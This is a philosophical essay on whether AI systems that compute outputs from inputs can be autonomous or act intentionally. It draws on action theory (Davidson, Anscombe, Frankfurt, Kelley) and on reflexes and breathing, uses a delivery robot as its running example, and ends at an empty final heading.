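# Autonomy, Intentional Action and AI Systems That Compute Outputs from Inputs

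## The question and the meanings of its terms

Autonomy means self-rule. In ancient Greece the word described city-states that governed themselves, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*. People now apply it to patients who refuse an operation, to living cells and to machines that work without an operator. They disagree about whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can be autonomous, and part of the disagreement is about what the word means. One argument that it cannot, which starts from human action, is that an autonomous being does things on purpose, while an AI system merely computes outputs from inputs.

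A woman carrying a parcel along a pavement sees a man step out of a doorway, and she stops. On the next street, a delivery robot is carrying a similar parcel. Its camera registers a pedestrian, its software sends a braking command to the wheels, and the robot stops. Someone watching both could describe the two events in the same words. We would naturally add that the woman stopped on purpose, to avoid walking into the man, but it is much less clear what would make the same remark true or false of the robot.

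### The argument

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Autonomy requires intentional action.
2. A computed output is not an intentional action.
3. So a system that only computes outputs is not autonomous.

An agent is a being with the capacity to act. An intentional action is something an agent does on purpose, typically for a reason the agent has. Philosophers disagree about what makes a movement an intentional action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes that, in a very broad sense, anything that brings about a change in something else acts on it, but that philosophers usually reserve "agency" for the performance of intentional actions.

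Premise 1 states only a necessary condition for autonomy. Showing that the robot stopped on purpose would refute premise 2, but the robot might still lack other things that autonomy requires.

Premise 2 can be read as a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that computing an output does not, by itself, make the output an intentional action. Few people would dispute this, since a pocket calculator computes outputs without acting intentionally. The strong claim is that nothing a system does by computing can be an intentional action, whatever else is true of the system. Which claim the argument needs depends on what "only computes" means in the conclusion. If it means that the system computes and has nothing else that intentional action requires, the weak claim is enough, but someone has to show that actual robots fit that description. If it means just that everything the system does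 comes about by computation, the robot easily fits the description, but the argument needs the strong claim.

### Autonomous agents and autonomous events

Premise 1 is also ambiguous. It could mean that a being is autonomous only if it can act intentionally (the agent reading), or that a particular thing a being does is autonomous only if that thing is an intentional action (the event reading).

In *Autonomy in chimpanzees*, Beauchamp and Wobber (2014) apply the concept of autonomy to both individuals and events within a few lines. They write that an individual "could not be autonomous unless he or she acted intentionally", then class unintended acts, such as an ape accidentally dropping its food, as nonautonomous.

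Bioethicists have a practical reason to distinguish autonomous people from autonomous actions, because a doctor needs to know both whether a patient is competent in general and whether this particular consent counts. A bioethics chapter titled *Autonomy* describes most adults as autonomous agents because they have the capacity for autonomous action, but adds that some of what they do is not autonomous, for example when they are heavily drugged or furious. According to the chapter, a person performs an action autonomously if and only if she performs it intentionally, with sufficient understanding and sufficiently free of controlling influences, and she decided, or could have decided, whether to perform it in light of her values. In the chapter's example, a woman lends money autonomously because she intends a loan and not a gift, understands that the other person will owe her the money, is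 neither coerced by anyone nor driven by a compulsion, and could have refrained had she concluded that she ought not to lend it.

In *Medical Ethics Needs a New View of Autonomy*, Walker (2014) argues that it is a mistake to judge autonomy one action at a time. She criticizes Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which sets conditions for autonomous choices and actions rather than for autonomous persons. She thinks medical ethics should be about respect for the person.

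Now suppose the woman on the pavement froze before she had taken anything in, and only then noticed the man. Her freezing was not autonomous on the event reading, but she is as autonomous as she was a minute earlier on the agent reading, because she can act intentionally and often does.

Under the agent reading, proving that one braking command was not an intentional action does not show whether the robot is autonomous, just as a hiccup does not show whether a person is. Premise 2 would have to hold for everything the robot can do. Under the event reading, the argument establishes only that none of the robot's outputs is autonomous. Concluding that the robot itself is not autonomous requires a further premise, that an autonomous system must be capable of at least some autonomous actions. That premise is plausible, but the three-step argument does not include it.

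### Three senses of autonomy

Engineers mostly use "autonomy" to mean operational autonomy, which is working for some time without human intervention. *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". A later draft, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), keeps this wording and also allows for degrees of autonomy, which depend on the quality of the decision-making and on independence from people. Both texts define a robot as a programmed mechanism with some degree of autonomy. The word "intended" most naturally means that people intended the tasks, and the definition does not require the robot to intend anything.

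Tollon argues in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?* that "autonomous" is the wrong word to use about the design of AI systems, even in this modest sense, because people are involved throughout the development cycle. He draws on the computer scientist Richard Alterman, who describes how developers prepare a system, run it, meet an error, fix it and run it again. The delivery robot, for example, brakes unaided on Tuesday because somebody repaired its pedestrian detector on Monday. Tollon's objection does not change the fact that nobody was steering the robot when it braked.

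When we talk about persons, the sense of autonomy that matters is self-government, which means directing one's conduct by one's own values or reasons. The bioethics chapter *Autonomy* cites the Belmont Report, a United States government document on research ethics, for the idea of a person who can deliberate about personal goals and act as that deliberation directs. Theories differ over what else a self-governing person needs. The woman with the parcel plausibly qualifies, because she would rather not hurt strangers and could consider whether she stood by that preference if someone asked her. Wheeler's handbook chapter on the ethics of AI, also titled *Autonomy*, explains how this sense differs from the engineer's. A self-driving car governs itself in the mild sense that people cede some control to it within its domain. For Wheeler, a fully autonomous agent has to arrive at its own life-plan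 and revise it in light of experience and evidence.

Biologists and philosophers of biology also use "autonomy" to mean self-maintenance, which belongs to a system that produces and preserves itself by its own activity. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) grounds natural agency in organisms' continual fabrication and assembly of their own physical components. The woman's body does this even while she stands still on the pavement, but when one of the robot's wheels wears out, a mechanic has to replace it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proposal by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues on which bacteria are minimal agents because they regulate their exchanges with their surroundings and maintain themselves by metabolism, without mentally representing a goal. Present robots do not meet that proposal's conditions for minimal agency.

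Premise 1 has more support in some of these senses than in others. It is widely accepted for self-government. Beauchamp and Wobber see a strong convergence among theorists on self-governance as the starting point, and they list two basic conditions for it, liberty (the absence of controlling influences) and agency (self-initiated intentional action). ISO's definition of operational autonomy does not support the premise. The bacterium is a problem for the premise in the self-maintenance sense, because it keeps itself going without, as far as anyone can tell, doing anything on purpose.

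It is therefore easy to switch from one sense of "autonomy" to another partway through the argument. Someone may assert premise 1 about self-government, where it is most plausible, and finish with a conclusion that listeners take operationally, as if the delivery robot could not cross town without a supervisor. The premises don't support that conclusion. The opposite mistake occurs when a buyer reads "autonomous" in a sales brochure and supposes that the machine has aims of its own. The argument can also be confused with one about self-maintenance. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* holds that algorithms are, and always will be, tools for real agents, and contrasts them with organisms that manufacture themselves. Its conclusion is similar, but it does not rest on premise 1. Whether failing to build oneself counts against governing oneself is still an open question; Wheeler remarks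 that the connection between the biological notion and the usual one in ethics "would need to be worked out".

The similar word "autonomic" adds to the confusion. It shares a root with "autonomy", from the Greek for "self" and "law", and an old version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) accordingly explains being autonomous as being a law to oneself. An autonomic process, however, is a bodily process, such as heartbeat or digestion, that the nervous system normally regulates without any decision by the person. When the man steps out of the doorway, the woman's heart speeds up by itself. She does not do this on purpose, and autonomic processes are standard examples of what people do not do on purpose. Within the same second, she also does something on purpose. The fact that a machine runs by itself therefore does not settle whether its behaviour is more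 like her heartbeat or her intentional action.

### What it is to compute an output

An algorithm is a finite set of exact instructions for getting from an input to an output, which a person or a machine can follow without having to judge what the instructions mean. The input is the data the algorithm starts with, and the output is the result. For the delivery robot, the input at a given moment might be a camera image and readings from its distance sensors, and the output might be a number that sets the brakes.

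A system's policy is the rule by which it selects an action, given its current input and its stored state. If x is the input, s the stored state and a the action, the policy is a function π with a = π(x, s). Some policies include a random draw, in which case x and s determine only the probability of each action. The same input can lead to different actions if the stored state differs. For example, given the same image of a man at the kerb, a robot may brake if its record of the previous second shows him walking towards the road, but not if it shows him standing still.

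A programmer can write a policy by hand, such as "brake if there is an object less than two metres ahead". A developer can also let a training procedure adjust a large set of numbers until the robot's braking fits a set of examples. In that case nobody wrote the rule, but a computer still applies it by following an algorithm. "Computes outputs from inputs" therefore describes very different systems, including the emergency braking in an ordinary car and a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece from the text so far.

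Engineers call whatever a policy selects an "action". ISO uses the word similarly when it defines a robot's control program as the instructions that determine its capabilities, actions and responses. In this sense, the word does not imply a purpose. If it did, premise 2 would be false by definition.

The robot's output is also distinct from its stop. The output is the braking command, and the wheels stop a moment later. Similarly, signals travel down the woman's nerves before her legs halt, but the candidate for her intentional action is her stopping, not those signals. We should therefore compare her stopping with the robot's stopping. Premise 2 is relevant to that comparison only if it covers what the robot does by means of its outputs, and not just the numbers inside its controller.

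### Intentionality, free will and responsibility

Intentionality is the property mental states have of being about something, which is different from being done on purpose. The woman's belief that there is a man in front of her has intentionality because it is about the man, but she formed it by seeing him, not on purpose. The two notions are connected in the theory of action, because many philosophers explain an intentional action by beliefs and desires, which are states with content. On those theories, it would be hard to argue that a robot without such states acts intentionally, though having them would not by itself mean that the robot had done anything on purpose.

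Writers on technology sometimes use the word in another way. Tollon reports that Deborah Johnson denies that computers can be moral agents but grants them a kind of intentionality, because their designers have built human purposes into how they function. In her sense, a search engine has intentionality but a hammer does not. The delivery robot has it too, since somebody designed it to stop for pedestrians. This is true whether or not the robot's internal record of a pedestrian is about the man, and whether or not the robot stopped on purpose.

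Free will is the capacity to choose and control one's actions. Theories differ on whether it requires open alternatives, or some events that earlier events do not determine. The numbered argument does not mention free will, but people often bring it in without saying so. According to Tollon, Johnson and her co-author Merel Noorman accept that machines are autonomous in the engineering sense but deny that they are autonomous in the moral sense, because machines do not freely choose how to act. Tollon objects that Johnson's case presupposes a contested theory, on which free action is incompatible with determinism and human decisions are not determined. Anyone who adopts this theory has to settle the dispute about human freedom before addressing robots. He notes that other accounts of autonomy avoid this problem, such as those that define it as the ability to act in accordance with one's aims,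 or free of coercion and manipulation. Wheeler, however, regards autonomy and free will as conceptually intertwined. Still, we can ask whether the woman stopped on purpose without first asking whether the laws of nature left her any alternative.

Moral responsibility is being open to praise or blame for what one does. Tollon gives the case of a military drone that flies a strike by itself to a location programmed by a human being, where civilians turn out to be present. The drone was operationally autonomous from take-off, but the blame falls on people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a person may govern herself without being able to tell right from wrong, and may then do wrong without being to blame. People can also be blamed for things they did not do intentionally. If the woman had been looking at her phone and knocked the man over, she would not have done it on purpose,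 but he could still reasonably have blamed her.

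## What makes a movement an intentional action

If the woman had knocked the man over while looking at her phone, that would still have been something she did, though not on purpose. If a cyclist had crashed into her and thrown her against him, his fall would not have been her doing at all. Philosophers of action try to explain what separates the things people do from the things that merely happen to them, and what separates the things they do on purpose from the other things they do. Ludwig Wittgenstein, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, asked what is left over if we subtract the fact that a man's arm goes up from the fact that he raises it. Premise 2 of the argument about AI depends on the answer, since nobody can show that a robot's stopping lacks this extra element without knowing what it is.

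### One event, several descriptions

Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), and Donald Davidson, in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), both hold that one action can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. He also unknowingly alerts a burglar to his presence. Davidson counts this as one action, a single movement of the man's finger, with four descriptions. Wanting to turn on the light was the man's reason for flipping the switch but not for alerting the burglar, even though these were the same event. The action was therefore intentional when described as flipping the switch and unintentional when described as alerting the burglar.

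In "Agency" (1971), Davidson uses this idea to say which events are actions. A person is the agent of an event if and only if what he did was intentional under some description. Suppose a man intentionally empties his cup, thinking it contains tea, when it contains coffee. He spills the coffee unintentionally, but spilling it is still his action because it is the same event as emptying the cup. If somebody else jogs his hand and the coffee spills, the spill is not his action, because there is no description under which he did it intentionally. Mistakes count as actions for the same reason. Misreading a sign cannot be intentional, but it is an action because the person is intentionally reading the sign.

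The collision on the pavement fits this pattern. The woman with the phone was walking forward on purpose, and this caused the man to fall, so she knocked him over. When the cyclist throws her against him, no description of her movement makes it intentional. Some philosophers count actions differently. Alvin Goldman treats alerting the burglar as a separate action that turning on the light "generates". But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, intentional action is the more basic notion on both views, and unintentional actions depend on it.

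When a queen kills a king by pouring poison into his ear, Davidson counts her moving her hand and her killing the king as one action, which is over once her hand has moved, even if the king dies later. He argues that she has nothing left to do after that. Moving her hand was doing something that caused the king's death, and doing that is killing him. Davidson concludes that all our actions are movements of our bodies, provided that "movement" also covers standing still and mental acts such as deciding and computing.

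Davidson holds that raising her arm is a person's own action, even though she also brings about the muscle contractions and brain events that have to come first. One might object that those earlier events are all she really brings about. But she intends to do whatever it takes to raise her arm, and the events in her brain are part of what it takes. She intends them and knows about them under the description "whatever it takes to raise my arm," even if she knows nothing about neurons.

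This matters for premise 2. An account of the woman's nerves and muscles and the remark that she stopped to avoid the man can both be true. In the same way, a controller's computing a braking command does not by itself rule out that the robot stopped to avoid the man. To defend the premise, one has to show that descriptions such as "it stopped to avoid the man" are never true of the robot. Even a complete record of the computation would not show this unless we knew what makes such a description true.

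The way we ordinarily describe actions gives some evidence of who counts as an agent. We readily extend the description of a person's action to include its consequences, which Joel Feinberg called the accordion effect. If Jones hits a ball with a bat and the ball breaks a window, we say that Jones broke the window, but we do not say that the bat did. We also say that the ball broke it, but Davidson thinks this only means that the ball's motion caused the breakage. He treats the accordion effect as a mark of agency but admits that it does not explain why Jones's swing was an action. The effect is little help in deciding whether a robot is an agent. If the delivery robot's sudden stop trips a jogger, people will probably say that the robot tripped her, but they could mean this in the way they say that Jones broke the window or in the way they say that the ball did.

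### Reasons as causes

Anscombe explained what makes an action intentional under a description such as "flipping the switch" by using a special sense of the question "Why?", which asks for the person's reason. If we ask the man why he alerted the burglar, he can reject the question by saying that he did not know he was doing so. For Anscombe, someone who acts intentionally has practical knowledge of what she is doing, which she does not get by observing herself. Davidson thinks this demands too much. A man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies may not know whether he is succeeding, only that he is trying. If all ten copies come out, he may well have made them intentionally. But Davidson agrees that the man must know what he is doing under some description, such as writing.

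Anscombe and the early Davidson agreed that acting intentionally is acting for a reason. In his 1963 paper, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", Davidson says that a reason consists of a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that the particular action is of that kind. A pro attitude is any attitude in favour of such actions, from a lifelong principle to a passing urge. The woman has a pro attitude towards not walking into people, and she believes that stopping is a way to avoid doing so. Someone can have a pro attitude towards an action without judging it worth doing. A man might have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint and never think it a good idea, even when he gives in.

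Davidson's more controversial thesis was that this pair of states causes the action. Several philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein held that giving someone's reason makes her action intelligible without naming a cause. A. I. Melden argued that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, and that an intention to signal a turn is logically connected to signalling intentionally. The standard reply, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that Melden confused events with descriptions of them. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the exposure and the burn are still two different things.

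Davidson's positive argument is that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose Larry wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and believes he can get either at Gus the Barber's. He goes there because he wants the haircut. Either desire, with the matching belief, would make the trip reasonable, so we cannot tell which was his reason from the fact that the trip was reasonable. Davidson answers that only the desire for a haircut, together with its matching belief, caused him to go.

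Philosophers who reject causal theories have to explain that "because" in some other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one proposal, which explains it by what the person would have done if things had been different. Mary eats asparagus for her health and not for the taste if she would have eaten it even if it weren't delicious, but wouldn't have eaten it if it weren't healthy. This test identifies Mary's reason correctly, but a defender of the causal theory can still ask why she would have behaved in these ways, and will suggest that her desire to be healthy moves her.

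On the causal theory as many of its defenders now state it, the woman's stopping came about as follows:

1. She wanted to avoid walking into the man, and she believed that stopping would achieve this.
2. The desire and the belief together caused her to intend to stop.
3. The intention caused her legs to halt.

David Velleman called this "the standard story of action". The story does not require the woman on the pavement to deliberate, and she hardly has time to. Davidson remarks that someone may intend to build a squirrel house without having decided to build it or reasoned about it.

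Davidson's 1963 theory did not include the second step. He then thought that when we mention the intention with which somebody acted, we are redescribing the action in terms of its reasons, not referring to a further state of the person. He changed his mind partly because a man may intend to build the squirrel house and never pick up a hammer. The man still has the intention, even though there is no action to redescribe.

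Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), argued that intentions cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, one of his reasons is that desires do not settle what to do. A woman may want clean teeth and believe that she can get them only by going to the dentist, yet do nothing for months, until she intends to go. Bratman also thinks of intentions as parts of plans. If she intends to see the dentist on Thursday, she has to work out how to get there, and she cannot rationally intend to spend the same day in a distant city, although she can rationally want to do both.

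### Causation in the wrong way

The three steps can all take place without an intentional action. In "Freedom to Act" (1973), Davidson describes a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that he would be if he loosened his hold. This want and this belief unnerve him so much that his grip slackens. They gave him a reason to loosen his hold and caused him to do so, but he did not do it intentionally, and he may never have chosen to do it. Adding an intention does not solve the problem. In *A Control Theory of Action*, Kelley discusses a version in which the climber intends to drop his partner, and the intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes and he lets go.

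Philosophers call this problem causal deviance. It can also arise after a person has acted. In an example that Davidson borrows from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man fired the gun intentionally, but it would be odd to say that he killed the victim intentionally. Requiring that the result come about roughly as the person planned seems promising here, but it does not solve the climber's case, because the deviance there occurs before he has done anything.

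The climber's problem could arise in a machine. Suppose the delivery robot's software registers a pedestrian and selects braking, but the extra work overheats a circuit board, the power fails and the wheels lock before the command arrives. The robot stopped because its software selected braking, but the stop was an accident, and it would be one even if we were certain that the robot intended to stop.

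Defenders of the causal theory have tried to say what "the right way" is. Alfred Mele requires the intention to be the proximate cause of the action, so an attack of nerves cannot come between them. Others look at whether the movement is sensitive to the situation. A climber who was letting go on purpose would have opened his hand wider if the rope had been sticky, and would have tried something else if he had noticed that the rope was latched to his hips. The nervous climber's hand would have slackened regardless. Kieran Setiya, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires the desire both to cause the behaviour and to continue guiding it towards its object. On all three proposals, the nervous climber did not let go intentionally. The last two also suggest why his case seems so clear, since his state of mind caused the movement but did not guide it.

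Davidson continued to believe that reasons cause intentional actions, but he despaired of spelling out the right way for them to do so. He gave up the hope he had expressed in 1963 of stating sufficient conditions for an intentional action. The causal theory can be true even if nobody ever states those conditions, but without them nobody can use it as a checklist for whether a robot's movement is an intentional action.

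### Guidance

Harry Frankfurt thought that causal theorists were wrong to look for what makes a movement an action in what happens before it. In "The Problem of Action" (1978), he proposed that a movement is an action if the agent guides it while it is taking place. He starts from purposive behaviour, which he defines, in a passage Carter quotes, as behaviour whose course is subject to adjustments that make up for forces which would otherwise interfere with it. Purposive movement is action only if the agent guides it. A person's pupils, for example, move purposively when they widen as the light fades, but widening them is not something she does, because a mechanism in her eye guides the movement and she does not.

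A person can guide a movement without intervening in it. In Frankfurt's example, a car is coasting downhill under gravity alone, and the driver leaves the controls as they are because he is satisfied with its speed and direction. He is still guiding the car, because he is ready and able to intervene if he needs to. Similarly, a woman walking along an empty pavement may not correct a single step, but she would if she trod on a loose slab. The nervous climber cannot intervene in this way, because once his hand begins to slacken, nothing he wants or notices affects how it slackens.

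Frankfurt's account explains the climber case well, but many causal theorists believe they can account for guidance too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* lists several who have argued this, including Mele and Bishop. If an intention can sustain and correct a movement as well as start it, guidance may just be another function of intentions. To show that it is not, Frankfurt needs an example of guidance without intention, and he uses spiders.

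The lecture slides *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* reconstruct his reasoning as follows. Some events in a spider's life are its own actions, while others merely happen to it. The same contrast exists in people. But spiders do not have intentions or deliberate about what to do, so intention cannot explain the contrast in spiders. Since the contrast is the same, intention cannot explain it in people either.

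Spiders clearly do things. A spider that walks across a table directs its own legs, which an older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a low-level kind of active doing. If a draught blows the spider off the table, the spider has not done anything. It is less clear whether spiders have intentions. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* asks whether we can be sure they have none, and refers students to work on spider cognition by Robert Jackson and Fiona Cross.

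A simple intention might be an internal state that represents the far side of the table as the spider's destination and steers its legs until it arrives. Whether spiders have such states depends partly on whether we need them to explain what spiders do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kim Sterelny has argued that we can sometimes explain an animal's behavior as well by its drives, which need not represent anything, as by its desires. Davidson set a far higher standard, holding that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires.

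If spiders do have simple intentions, Frankfurt's argument fails as it stands. But such an intention is not part of a plan that the spider could reconsider, and it need not have come from anything like Larry's desire and belief. It shares little with an intention in Bratman's sense except that it represents a result and steers towards it. Anyone who says that this is enough for a spider to have an intention would need a further reason to deny that a robot has one when it represents a destination and steers towards it.

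I think a causal theorist could instead deny that the contrast is the same in spiders and people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can treat the standard theory as an account of intentional agency, one central kind of agency, and accept that there are more basic kinds.

Frankfurt's conclusion is also about action in general, while the argument about AI is about intentional action. A spider that guides its legs without intending anything would be an agent but would not be doing anything on purpose.

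Other philosophers have since used Frankfurt's idea to explain passive, automatic and habitual actions without treating psychological states as causes. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021), a critical review, finds these versions problematic. It recommends Anscombe's approach instead, because that approach preserves another of Frankfurt's claims, that actions and mere movements are inherently different.

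### Control

The dispute over spiders reflects a wider complaint about starting from human intentional action. In the summary of her short book *Agency* (2026), Elisabeth Pacherie observes that philosophers who start there find it difficult to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency. Kelley begins with a broader class, which she calls reflexive action and which consists of movements that count as a success by the agent's own standards. She argues that such an action is a movement the mover controls, and that control has three conditions.

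- **Aim.** During the movement, the agent represents it as something to bring about, and this representation belongs to the agent and not just to some part of it.
- **Modal support.** The success is not a fluke. The movement would still have matched the aim if the circumstances, or the aim itself, had been slightly different.
- **Explanation.** The aim helps to explain why the movement had this support. The rest of the explanation lies in the agent's own mind and body, or in outside means that the agent makes use of.

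Kelley illustrates the modal condition with two basketball players. One can make a free throw when tired, in cold air, and indoors or out. The other can choose between a clean shot and several kinds of bounce off the hoop or backboard, but only in very precise conditions. Both control their throws, but in different ways. Kelley's digestion example shows why the explanatory condition is necessary. Digestion copes with many disturbances, but if a man feels his stomach gurgle and forms the aim of digesting, his aim does not explain what his stomach is already doing.

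Kelley, unusually, thinks that the climber has a little control over dropping his partner, since he intended to drop him and would have become just as nervous in a range of similar circumstances. Whether the drop is therefore an action depends on how much control we require. She denies that he has the kind of control that intentional action needs, but she does not specify exactly what that kind is in her general theory. Deviance therefore remains a problem for anyone who wants to know whether a movement was intentional. She does hold that intentional action requires some conscious access to what one is doing. For example, a pianist's exact finger movement may be her action without being intentional under a description of its details, because the pianist has no idea what they are.

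Kelley gives the example of paralysed people who can move a prosthetic limb through a brain implant that communicates with a nearby computer. A person who kicks in this way need only intend to kick, and Kelley counts the kick as her action. The computer turns signals from her brain into commands for the limb, so the kick depends on a computed output, as the robot's stop does. The example shows that a movement can be an intentional action even when a computation helps to produce it. But the person supplies the aim, so the example does not establish that the robot acts.

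Two other recent proposals do not appeal to intentions. *On Action and Integration* (2025) discusses John Hyman's view that to act is to cause a change, and that a change counts as a human being's action only if it results from her cognitive and motor systems working together. This gives a reason, independent of what she intended, to deny that the widening of her pupils is her action. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines an agent by its ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways, and explicitly includes artificial agents. Neither condition is obviously enough for doing something on purpose. For example, a system might model the results of braking without favouring any of them.

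### What any agent would need

None of these accounts specifies what an agent must be made of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causal theory allows that a being can act intentionally if it is functionally organised so that its desires, beliefs and intentions would cause the right movements in the right way. The delivery robot would need a state that favours avoiding collisions and another that represents braking as a way to avoid one. If Bratman is right, it would also need a state that commits it to braking, and this state would have to control how the robot stops as well as trigger the stop. A robot that brakes for any object within two metres could stop just as reliably without any of these states.

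Anscombe's account requires the robot to know what it is doing without observing its own movements. Frankfurt's account requires less. The robot must be ready and able to correct its movement, like a driver who lets a car coast but can still steer or brake. Many machines make corrections, but so do the pupils of our eyes, which we do not guide ourselves, so the guidance must belong to the robot as a whole. Kelley suggests that guidance is the agent's own when one of the agent's aims directs it.

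These requirements support the weak reading of premise 2 but not the strong one, because none of them rules out an aim or intention that a computation realises. Anyone who holds the strong reading needs a separate argument that no computation could realise one.

Even a robot that represented stopping as something to bring about might fail Kelley's aim condition. She raises the same doubt about a heating and ventilation system. It is unclear whether such a system represents a goal or whether we only talk as if it did, and any goal it does represent may belong to the person who built it.

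## Autonomic processes, reflexes and the self-maintenance of organisms

The human body contains many regulators that work like a heating system. A sensor measures some quantity, a controller compares it with a target level, and an effector, such as a muscle or a gland, brings it back towards that level. These regulators keep a person alive, yet we rarely describe what they do as something the person does. The delivery robot's braking also runs from a sensor through a controller to an effector, so our reason for not attributing the regulators' work to the person matters for premise 2.

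### Two reflexes

If the woman with the parcel crouches to tie a shoelace and stands up again, gravity draws blood into her legs. Less blood returns to her heart, so the pressure in her arteries falls. Nerve endings in the walls of the large arteries of her neck and chest fire faster the more those walls stretch, so they now fire more slowly. Their signals reach the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem. Cells there reduce activity in the vagus nerve, whose signals slow the heart, and increase activity in the sympathetic nerves, whose signals speed up the heart and narrow the blood vessels. The pressure rises, the artery walls stretch again, the nerve endings fire faster and the correction weakens. Physiologists call this loop the baroreflex. It makes most of the correction within seconds, and the woman notices at most a moment's dizziness.

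Now suppose she touches a hot pan. Nerve endings in her fingertips send signals to her spinal cord, where cells excite the muscles that bend her arm and inhibit the ones that straighten it. Her hand jerks back. Other signals continue to her brain, and she typically feels the pain only after her hand has started moving. This withdrawal reflex responds to a single event, whereas the baroreflex regulates blood pressure continuously. The two reflexes also use different muscles. People have no ordinary voluntary control over the muscle in the walls of their blood vessels, but they also use the muscles that pull a hand off a pan for voluntary actions, such as lifting a cup.

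So the kind of muscle involved can't explain why a reflex isn't an action. Reflexes are useful to the woman, who has good reason to want blood in her head and no burn on her fingers. But a person can have a reason for something that happens without its happening for that reason, as with Larry's trip to the barber. Her wish not to burn herself plays no part in causing the jerk. A withdrawal reflex can even survive an injury that cuts the lower spinal cord off from the brain. A pinprick to the foot may then make the leg draw up, though the person neither feels the pin nor intends to move. Davidson would say that such a movement isn't intentional under any description, and Frankfurt would add that a mechanism in the person, rather than the person, guided it.

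People can sometimes resist a reflex. A cook who has picked up a dish that is too hot may keep hold of it on purpose until she reaches the table. If she could have held on but let the reflex take its course, it is less clear whether she let go on purpose.

### Breathing

Breathing raises the same difficulty in a harder form. *fMRI studies evaluating central respiratory control in humans*, a review by Ciumas, Rheims and Ryvlin (2022), describes how the medulla generates the basic rhythm while centres in the pons, just above it, smooth the change from breathing in to breathing out. The main signal is carbon dioxide. When it builds up in the blood it forms carbonic acid, sensors near the medulla respond to the acidity, and breathing increases. Oxygen has a strong effect only when its level becomes very low. All of this regulation continues during sleep.

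A swimmer can also control her breathing voluntarily. Ciumas and colleagues trace voluntary breathing to the motor and premotor areas of the cortex, the prefrontal areas that take part in decisions, and the thalamus. She can hold her breath before a dive, but not indefinitely, because many brain regions respond to rising carbon dioxide and falling oxygen and eventually override her will not to breathe. The sensors that detect these changes also help produce the unpleasant feeling of breathlessness, so she notices the shortage before she has to breathe.

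*Agentially Controlled Action* uses the example of breathing to argue against a family of theories that developed from Frankfurt's example of the coasting driver. On these theories, a movement is an action because the agent could intervene in it, whether or not she does. Helen Steward emphasizes the power to stop, reverse or redirect a movement at any instant. Yair Levy requires the capacity and opportunity to stop and to continue the movement intentionally. Ezio Di Nucci adds that an action is intentional only if the agent can reasonably be expected to know what she is doing.

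The quiet breathing of a woman reading a book meets all of these conditions. She can stop or continue it at will, she can be expected to know that she is breathing, and she would notice and breathe harder if her oxygen ran short. So the theories seem to imply that each breath is her action. But unnoticed breathing is a standard example of something that is not an action, and Di Nucci himself uses it as one.

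A defender could accept the result and call quiet breathing an action. People would then be acting from birth to death, perhaps even in deep sleep, since a sleeper may wake and gasp when her breathing fails. Oddly, though, if a man nearly drowned and temporarily lost the ability to override his breathing, it would stop being an action while he was struggling to breathe.

Di Nucci and Levy argue that our control over breathing and blinking is too limited to count, because we cannot refrain from either indefinitely. *Agentially Controlled Action* replies that nobody can hold an arm up indefinitely either, and adds cases that have no time limit. People with a fear of swallowing can avoid it for long stretches, and a determined person could presumably control her posture all day, though it would make her miserable. Requiring the agent to be aware that she could intervene does little to exclude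 such cases. Explicit awareness is too strict a requirement, since a driver who changes gear without thinking about how to correct a botched change is still in control. Requiring only tacit awareness would not exclude quiet breathing, where it is also present.

Frankfurt's followers could also ask what the success of the movement depends on. If the coasting driver lost her readiness to steer, the car would leave the road at the first unexpected bend, but if the reader lost her power to take a deep breath, she would in most circumstances breathe as well as before, because her brainstem controls her breathing. On this amended view, a person guides a movement only if its success depends in large part on her own readiness to intervene. The view correctly implies that the reader does not guide her breathing, and it does so without making actual intervention necessary for guidance. However, it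 makes guidance a matter of degree, and the bare capacity to intervene is no longer sufficient for it.

*Agentially Controlled Action* concludes, more radically, that an agent controls a movement only by affecting it as it unfolds, though the effects can be small. The article draws on work by Wayne Wu and Denis Buehler on attention, and by Chandra Sripada on choices that take a few hundred milliseconds. The coasting driver is acting because she keeps watching the road and keeps deciding to leave the wheel alone. If her mind drifted to an argument at work, she would no longer be in control. This view separates deliberate breaths from quiet ones, but it has trouble accounting for absent-minded actions. The article counts fiddling with one's hair as something a person does, and it is not obvious that this involves any attention or decision.

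The cortex and the brainstem are both parts of a person, so why should activity in the cortex count as her contribution when activity in the brainstem does not? Buehler answers that the executive system, which directs attention, coordinates the work of the other systems, while the breathing centres do not. A robot could be organised similarly, with a simple circuit for its emergency brake and a planner that takes account of routes and deadlines and can override the circuit. On Buehler's criterion, the planner's interventions would more plausibly count as the robot's own than the circuit's would. The fact that both parts compute would not settle whether either one's interventions are the robot's own.

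### Pulse and goosebumps

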